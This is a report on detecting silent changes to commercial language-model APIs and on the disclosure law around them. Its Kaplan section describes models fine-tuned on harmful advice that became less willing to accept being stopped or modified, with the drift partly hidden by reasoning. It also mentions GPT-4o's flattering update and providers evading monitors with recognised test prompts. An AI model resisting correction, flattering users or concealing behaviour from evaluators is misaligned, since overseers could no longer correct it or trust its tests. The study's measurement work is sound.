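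*Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?* reports tests from the summer of 2024 that compared 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models, with the weights Meta had published. Eleven failed, at a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Together AI, though according to the paper the company had no advance knowledge of the study. A failed test doesn't mean that the service is worse or its owner dishonest, because differences in the serving software can also alter replies.

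Cai and colleagues tested whether such methods would catch a provider trying to cheat. A classifier trained to recognise each model's style did no better than guessing when the substitute was the same model at lower precision, with accuracy between 48.7% and 51.7%. Asking the model for its name also failed, since a system prompt can supply a false one. Benchmark scores barely changed, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.17% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits. Gao and colleagues' test caught the substitution less than 20% of the time for smaller models. For larger models, its performance fell to chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the substitute.

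Log probabilities gave a stronger signal, but many services don't return them, and comparing them with a reference requires a copy of the weights. *DiFR* (2025) describes another method, which compares one reply per prompt from the service with about 100 from a local copy of the model. Outsiders have no copy of OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models, so they can only compare the API's current replies with ones someone saved before the change.

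### Cheap alarms for continuous monitoring

Regular monitoring with long tests is expensive. One project ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method, log-probability tracking, needs only one input token and one output token per request. It sends the letter "x" repeatedly, averages the log probability of each possible next token, and compares the averages from two periods. Retraining usually changes most of a model's weights at least slightly, so even a prompt unrelated to the retraining can reveal the change. In their experiments, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

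Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints hourly, over a total of more than four months, and flagged 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. To avoid false alarms, they counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average. One of the flagged changes affected GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. They flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o that Liu later suspected of changing in 2026. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

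Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a method that needs only the text. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word. If d is the difference between the two tokens' scores inside the model and T is the temperature, the first token's share is

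1/(1 + e^(−d/T)).

When d = 0, the share is 0.5 at any temperature. Suppose an update raises d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the share becomes 0.5025, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 0.99995, so a prompt that used to produce two words equally often now almost always produces the same one.

To find such prompts, the method sends random short inputs three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times for reference and three times at every later check. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three new samples will all agree a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. Using five prompts makes false alarms much rarer, since the samples would agree within every prompt by chance in only about one check in 1,000.

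Over 23 days, daily checks of 53 endpoints found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, which excluded expensive models, the method found usable prompts for 73% to 78%. The method fails if a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

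The table shows the cost of running each method every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Accuracy is the probability that a changed model gets a higher alarm score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two-sample test does badly because the tests included very small changes to open models.

| Method | What the tester needs | Yearly cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
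| 100 algebra questions | Text and the correct answers | $332 | 0.88 |
| Gao and colleagues' two-sample test | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Text, with the temperature at its minimum | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The border-input figures come from a later experiment on nine models, and the other figures come from an experiment on five. A provider could defeat any of these methods by recognising the test prompts and answering them with the old model. Ordinary changes can also hinder testing. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there more expensive.

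These alarms may also go off for changes that no user would notice, so somebody still has to measure the behaviour that matters, such as how the model refuses requests or, as in *AgentProv* (2026), which tools an agent chooses.

### Calibrating a test of conduct

Kaplan calibrates a behavioural test as a laboratory would calibrate a scale. He checks that it shows no change when nothing has changed and that it responds to changes of known size, then states the smallest change it can reliably detect. He wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require, and 30 about whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. He took another 35 questions, all harmful requests, from an existing benchmark. He tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase.

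Every version of each model answered every question twice, to show how much answers vary when the model hasn't changed. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

The smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, that was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Small changes in rare behaviour are much harder to establish. A study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to tell a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

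Kaplan created drift of known strength using the mixtures of correct and harmful medical advice described earlier, each containing 6,000 examples. He compared every result with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest test, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
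| Self-interest test, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest test, Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| The same, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

The first three rows give the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points. Measurements inside Qwen confirm that the training had changed the model even where reasoning kept the effect from showing in its answers. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the model's internal signals for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to those of the model trained only on harmful answers.

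A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run at 75%, the drop was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. Using 256 tokens of repeated dots or of one repeated sentence instead of reasoning reduced a 23-point drop to about 15 points, though this result is less certain.

The model didn't seem to be plotting in its reasoning and then giving a respectable answer, since that combination occurred in under 2% of replies. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no written reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first, or that reasoning restores the effect of its original safety training. Reasoning also brought every version close to a perfect score, which left less room for differences, but this can't account for a 30-point gap.

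Kaplan also ran a prompt-based version of the experiment. He placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation, written as if the original Qwen had given the answers, and tested the model with reasoning on. Its self-interest score stayed within one point of its score after 100 correct exchanges, but it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. Bad examples in the context caused misalignment in the experiments cited earlier, but that result evidently doesn't hold for every model and setting.

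An overall score can miss this kind of drift. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of conduct, the average score fell by only 2.6 points, which is within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. The calibration is limited because both models are small, Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, and he tested no provider's update. Scores for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so the server can cause a small drop even when the model hasn't changed. Results from a closed model behind an API could vary more, since the tester can't choose the server.

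### Which comparison points to which cause

Once a tester is confident that a model's behaviour has changed, they have to find the cause through controlled comparisons that vary one component while keeping the others fixed.

| Suspected cause | Comparison | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | The app against an API with the tester's own fixed prompt; old and new published prompts on one snapshot | The app changes but the API doesn't; the old text brings back the old replies |
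| New weights | Old and new snapshots with identical prompts and settings | The difference appears under many prompts, including none |
| Settings change | One snapshot with the default settings, then with the old values set explicitly | The old values bring back the old replies |
| Serving fault | One snapshot and the same requests at different times and through different cloud services | Failures affect only some requests, dates or services |

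In the business-plan example from the first section, the prompt edit lowered only the app's figure, while retraining lowered both the app's and the API's. A tester who saw only the app's figure change would therefore look for the cause in something the app adds.

If the provider edits the prompt and retrains at the same time, the app's rate of praise falls from 70% to 15%. Even a tester with access to all four combinations of old and new prompts and weights can't divide that drop uniquely between the two changes, because the split depends on which change is counted first. Changing the weights first lowers the rate by 35 points, and the new prompt then lowers it by another 20. In the opposite order, the prompt accounts for 50 points and the weights for 5. Testing all four combinations is still worthwhile because it shows how strongly the two changes interact.

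Each check in the table requires something the tester may not have. Replaying old prompts, as the New York Times did with Grok, works only if someone saved them, and comparing snapshots works only if the provider still serves the old one. A change that appears only in the app could come from its router, safety filters or memory rather than a prompt edit. Prompt edits can also affect the API, because a provider can add hidden instructions to API requests.

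A settings change can look like retraining. Kaplan's Qwen model trained on 75% harmful data gave acceptable answers to about 95% of the self-interest questions with reasoning on and about 57% with it off. If a provider turned reasoning off by default for such a model, users would see its behavior change sharply even though the weights were the same. The lower default effort in Claude Code, described earlier, was a milder change of this type, and users could reverse it.

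### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Serving faults are the hardest of the four causes to recognise because they can come and go. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of worse and inconsistent replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints first looked like normal variation. Anthropic eventually traced them to three overlapping bugs in its serving systems.

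*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, snowan's summary of Anthropic's account, describes three bugs that affected Claude, which runs on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Each kind of chip needs its own software adjustments. One bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another was a configuration mistake that corrupted output. The third was an error in translating code for Google's chips. It affected a step that finds the most likely next tokens, so the software could choose a bad token even when the model had calculated the probabilities correctly.

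The effects varied by model and date. According to a status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one bug affected a "small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September, with the impact growing from 29 August. A separate bug affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). At the peak, the faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Chauvin and colleagues (2026).

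A fault of that size could produce the inconclusive result in the earlier example. If it lowered accuracy by 25 points on 16% of requests, the average would fall by 4 points, from 84% to 80%. Before 29 August, when fewer requests were affected, the average would have fallen less. Cai and colleagues' experiment suggests that a comparison of whole replies could also miss the fault, since their test could not reliably detect a substitute model that produced a fifth of the replies.

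Outsiders would have had a better chance of detecting the routing bug by sending the same questions through several cloud services. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the main fix to 4 September, but its completion on Google's cloud to 16 September and on Amazon's to 18 September. For about two weeks, a model sold under one name could therefore behave differently depending on where the customer bought access. Repeating each question many times would also have helped trace the cause, because a fault that affects one request in six produces occasional bad failures, whereas new weights tend to shift the replies as a whole.

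Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's denial: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders could test part of this by comparing scores at busy and quiet hours, but if they found a difference, they couldn't tell whether it came from a deliberate policy or a bug that appears under heavy load.

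### What outsiders cannot determine

An outsider sees only how often each reply follows a given input. Those frequencies depend on the provider's weights, prompt, settings and serving software, and different combinations of these can produce the same frequencies. For example, context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it used to behave with one. If it worked perfectly, no question sent to the app could reveal whether the provider had deleted the prompt and changed the weights or had changed neither.

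An outsider cannot prove that nothing has changed. A test can only put an upper limit on the size of a change it missed. Kaplan's 75% model was within 3 points of its reference on self-interest with reasoning on, but 30 points worse with reasoning off. A provider could make any such limit meaningless by answering suspected test questions differently. If nobody measured the model before a suspected change and the provider has withdrawn the old version, outsiders can no longer compare the two.

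Customers could verify that the advertised model produced a reply if the provider ran it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can certify which software and weights it ran. When Cai and colleagues served a small Llama model this way on an Nvidia H100, total output fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but by 15% with only one. The provider would have to offer the service and give customers a way to check the certificate. The certificate also wouldn't show why the weights or software had changed since the last one.

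## Should a prompt edit count as a new version? Disclosure practice and law

When outsiders can't tell from a model's replies what has changed, they have to rely on the provider's records. If a provider gave every prompt edit a version number and a date, readers of a published test could tell which version of the product was tested. Few providers publish such records, and neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's law on frontier models clearly requires them for prompts.

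### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure with a scorecard of 29 questions, such as whether customers can request a model version that will never change. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. They also rated seven hosting services on four further questions, but six got the same score.

One person did the scoring, mostly around May 2026, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 evidence entries supported the scores. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples. These checks guard against factual errors, but they don't show whether a second scorer would have awarded the same points.

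The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, though access to Meta's API was restricted for part of the study. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results expressed as numbers | 7 of 9 |
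| Documentation of a fixed version that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that its aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed version available through the API | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match the model they are using to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to particular model versions | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind its chat app | 0 of 7 |

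OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 doesn't specify which snapshot produced its results. It lists them under the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07.

Anthropic is the only provider that names the version it evaluated. It says in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot. But some of the scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the API serves the snapshot it names.

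Contracts can discourage outsiders from filling the gap with their own tests. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking in their terms. Cohere, a Canadian company that came second with 22 points, prohibits it explicitly. The other five have broader clauses against using the service to build competing products, which may or may not cover an academic test. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

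### What an outsider can check

DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat pointed to ten successive releases. The company's release notes record the switches, so a researcher who wrote down the date of a test can look up which release the alias probably pointed to that day. Researchers cannot use the alias to access a release after it has been replaced.

Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a string of characters calculated from the deployment's files, so changing the files changes the string. Old deployments stay available, so a researcher who recorded the hash can request the same one a year later. Abraham and Bucknall found no stronger link between a test and a served model. Customers never see the files, so they still have to trust Replicate to run the deployment that the hash identifies.

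Neither method covers the prompt of a consumer app, but Anthropic publishes a dated history of its app's prompts. The entries for Claude Haiku 4.5 are dated 15 October 2025, 19 November 2025 and 18 January 2026, with the changes in bold. Someone who tested the app on 1 December 2025 can find the core prompt in use that day, though not any additions for tools or search.

Models from Claude 4.6 onwards have only one entry each in Anthropic's published prompt history. Anthropic says this is because each model identifier is now a single fixed snapshot. This is puzzling, because a company can still edit the prompt when the weights are fixed. The history doesn't show whether Anthropic now changes the core prompt only when it releases a new model, or also edits it between releases without adding an entry.

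xAI posts Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can compare two versions line by line and see when the company uploaded each one. The record can be incomplete, as it was in July 2025, when the instructions that xAI blamed weren't in it.

OpenAI's record of GPT-5.5 Instant has the opposite strengths. It describes intended effects but doesn't reveal the text of any prompt. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced the model on 5 May as ChatGPT's new default. Three changes under the same name followed within two months:

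- Later in May, OpenAI made the replies easier to read and less reliant on bullet points, according to the release notes quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*.
- On 9 June it began to extend improvements in personalisation to users of the free and Go plans. On the free plan, the model draws on a reduced set of past chats.
- On 24 June it updated the model to recognise users' goals better, keep track of long conversations, follow complex instructions and use location in shopping and local results. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) summarises the changelog entry.

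The technology journalist Graham Barlow called the June change a "quiet background update" in *ChatGPT has stopped taking your prompts so literally* (2026), though OpenAI had publicly listed it with a date. Readers can't tell from the summary of the entry whether OpenAI changed the weights, the prompt or the search software, any of which could have improved local results.

OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.5 Instant*, calls the model gpt-5.5-instant, a name that could refer to either the early May or late June version. The June change is a borderline case under Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update, because it has a date but no version name of its own. An outsider can use the date to decide when to repeat a test, but can't assume that the original safety results describe the updated model.

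### What counts as a modification under EU rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules for models. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and it counts any later development by the provider, before or after release, as part of the same model.

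OpenAI could therefore retrain GPT-5.5 Instant every month without creating a new model in the legal sense. But a provider must still keep its technical documentation up to date throughout the model's life. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the provider must also continuously assess and reduce the risks.

The compute threshold mentioned earlier applies only when another company modifies the model, as the law firm Orrick also notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). That company normally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute:

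C_modification > C_original / 3.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so for further training of the same network, the threshold is about a third of the original data. If the original run used 15 trillion tokens, the modification would need 5 trillion. Kaplan's fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, described in the previous section, used 6,000 examples. At 500 tokens each, that would be 3 million tokens, or 0.00002% of the original 15 trillion.

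Small training runs can thus change a model's behavior a great deal while staying far below the threshold, and a prompt edit can't reach it at all. However, the European Commission calls the threshold "indicative" and bases it on the broader question of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It also acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

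A voluntary code of practice comes closer to covering prompts. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the report must include the system prompt. The research organisation GovAI, in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, takes this to mean the prompts of all the company's own systems that use the model, and suggests checking them against prompts that outsiders have extracted.

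The company must update the report when the risk assessment behind it may no longer hold. Reasons include further post-training, access to additional tools, more computing power when the model answers, and material changes in how the company builds the model into its products. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation. For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

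A prompt edit that changes only tone would probably not require an update. An edit that removed a safeguard against helping with weapons probably would, because it could undermine the risk assessment. Grok's July 2025 instructions are harder to classify. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, and someone could argue that hate speech from a widely used chatbot qualifies. The incident happened a few weeks before the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year after that date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

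Most of this information goes to regulators. The code by Samwald and colleagues requires companies to give the AI Office an updated report within five business days of approving it internally. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A researcher trying to date a change in ChatGPT might therefore find nothing, even if the company had followed the code.

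### What counts as a modification in California

California's SB 53 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

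The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, it requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could therefore bind itself to treat certain prompt edits as substantial, or it could count only new weights.

Even under a broad definition of modification, developers could leave much of what users notice out of the required risk summaries, which cover only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For example, a report on Grok's July prompt could have omitted hate speech, and a report on the April 2025 version of GPT-4o could have omitted flattery.

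| Rule | Provider retrains its model | Provider edits a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Still the same model; documentation must stay current | Not addressed |
| EU code of practice | Updated report if the change could undermine the risk assessment | The same test, though most edits would probably not meet it |
| SB 53 | New report if the version is "substantially modified" | New report only if the developer treats the edit as a substantial modification |

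The table uses the EU texts of July 2025 and the California text from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, updated to 1 January 2026. The Commission expects to revise its guidelines as technology and the market develop, so anyone applying these rules at the end of 2026 should check for later amendments.

### Three triggers based on the change and its effects

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger for their graded duties, outlined earlier.

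| Trigger | Condition | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, safety classifier, retrieval system, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |
| Drift | Replies to a large set of test prompts move past a calibrated threshold | Update the model's documentation |
| Capability | Benchmark scores or refusals shift past a threshold, or a dangerous ability appears for the first time | Repeat the full evaluation and perhaps reconsider the model's legal status |

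Under this scheme, a prompt edit would count as a new version of the product but not as a new model. A researcher could cite Claude Haiku 4.5 with the prompt of 18 January 2026, much as Anthropic's published prompt history already allows. The need to repeat safety tests would depend on how much the model's behaviour had changed.

Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code would have required a log entry when it took effect on 16 April 2026. Users complaining about worse code could then have used the date to identify the edit as a possible cause. Anthropic's original tests found no drop in performance, so the capability trigger would not have required retesting before the company ran the broader set. That set showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, but it is unclear whether this would have been enough to require retesting, because Abraham and Bucknall don't propose a definite threshold.

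xAI says that it added the faulty Grok instructions by accident. A rule that relied on engineers to report their edits would have missed them, because a company can't report a change it doesn't know it has made. Automatic records of the complete input to the model would have captured the new lines.

The list of components also leaves out the weights, so a retraining run would create a duty only if it set off one of the other two triggers. OpenAI's flattering update did well on the company's prepared tests, so it might have set off neither unless the drift test included conversations that invite flattery. Adding weights to the list would fix this with little extra work, because a provider always knows when it has deployed new ones.

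Because scores vary by chance, a trigger also needs a minimum number of questions. If a provider used 500 fresh questions each time, an unchanged model that scores 84% on average would cross a 3-point threshold about one time in five. With 5,000 questions, false alarms would almost disappear.

### Burden, gaming and security

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost, the added exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes. The comparison shows that such rules can work in technical industries, but aircraft makers can't change their products as quickly as AI providers can edit a system prompt.

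Evidence from AI companies is more useful here. Anthropic's public system prompt history contains 29 entries for 17 models between July 2024 and July 2026. Excluding the first entry for each model leaves 12 edits in two years. Keeping a log of that size takes little work, though a complete log would also cover tools, classifiers and several other products. Repeated testing costs much more, which is a good reason to reserve it for edits that measurably change behaviour. Anthropic has promised to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt, so it apparently considers such testing affordable for an important product.

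Gaming by providers is a more serious problem. Abraham and Bucknall admit that the rotating or private tests they suggest won't entirely stop providers from tuning a model to the test. A provider could also divide a large change into small ones. If the threshold is 3 points and five successive edits each lower the model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 1 point, no single edit sets off the trigger, but the rate falls by 5 points in total. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation would prevent this.

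The component trigger is harder to game because it doesn't depend on a test score. A provider could still avoid it by training the contents of a prompt into the weights, which is another reason to include weights in the list.

The best argument against publishing everything is that the exact wording of a safety instruction, or a notice that a filter has become weaker, could help an attacker. Both legal texts allow companies to withhold such details. The text by Samwald and colleagues lets companies remove details from public summaries if they would undermine safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the AI Office receives the full report unless national security law forbids it. SB 53 permits redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original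 for five years.

The same approach would work for prompts. A provider could publish the date of an edit, the product it affects and the measured change in behaviour, while giving the sensitive lines only to a regulator. It could also publish a hash of the complete prompt. An auditor who later received the text could recompute the hash and confirm that the provider had not changed the prompt since the hash was published. A match would not prove that the model had received that prompt.

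Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, since users have already extracted many commercial prompts. Security concerns are therefore a reason to withhold a few lines for a while, but not to conceal that an edit took place.

A disclosure rule would be more useful if outsiders could check what the provider discloses. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period.

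### What companies building on a model can do

A business that builds on someone else's model can't make the provider disclose its edits, but it can test a new version before using it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a three-part procedure. A "production contract" states what the model must do for the business's application. A set of tests, grouped by the kind of harm a failure would cause, measures whether it does. A "compatibility gate" stops the update for review if any group of tests scores below its threshold.

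One example is an assistant that writes code for a company's servers. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all its structured data must have the right format, and none of its code may fail a security check. Because each threshold is separate, better database code can't hide a new security flaw in an average score. If an update fails, the company can change its prompt or workflow, or switch to a fallback model, then rerun the tests.

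Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable across models, but output varied on tasks that required structured data. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in data the prompt hadn't requested. Either change could break software that expects a particular format, even if the answer was otherwise correct.

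They also report that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suggest that a silent change to Anthropic's infrastructure was the cause. Ordinary sampling could explain a single failure just as well, particularly since they found that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. They used Claude's website, where Anthropic's own system prompt applies, so a business that calls the API should test through the API with its own prompt and settings.

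Three to five runs are too few for a strict gate. If a model fails a task with probability p, it will pass n independent runs in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that breaks the format 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row. A company needs about 300 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would fail at least one of those runs 95% of the time. A company that requires 300 runs without a failure will therefore reject many models that it could have used safely with a simple format check and a retry.

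The gate also works only if the company decides when the update arrives. A company using a snapshot can keep the old version in service while it tests the new one. If it uses an alias, customers may encounter the change before the company has tested it, and the tests can then only detect problems that are already live. A company that has to use an alias should run a small set of tests every day and have a fallback ready.

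Providers eventually withdraw model snapshots, but another host may keep one available longer. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later by Abraham and Bucknall's count. A customer could have used that time to test a replacement, after checking that Claude 3 Haiku behaved the same on Amazon's service.
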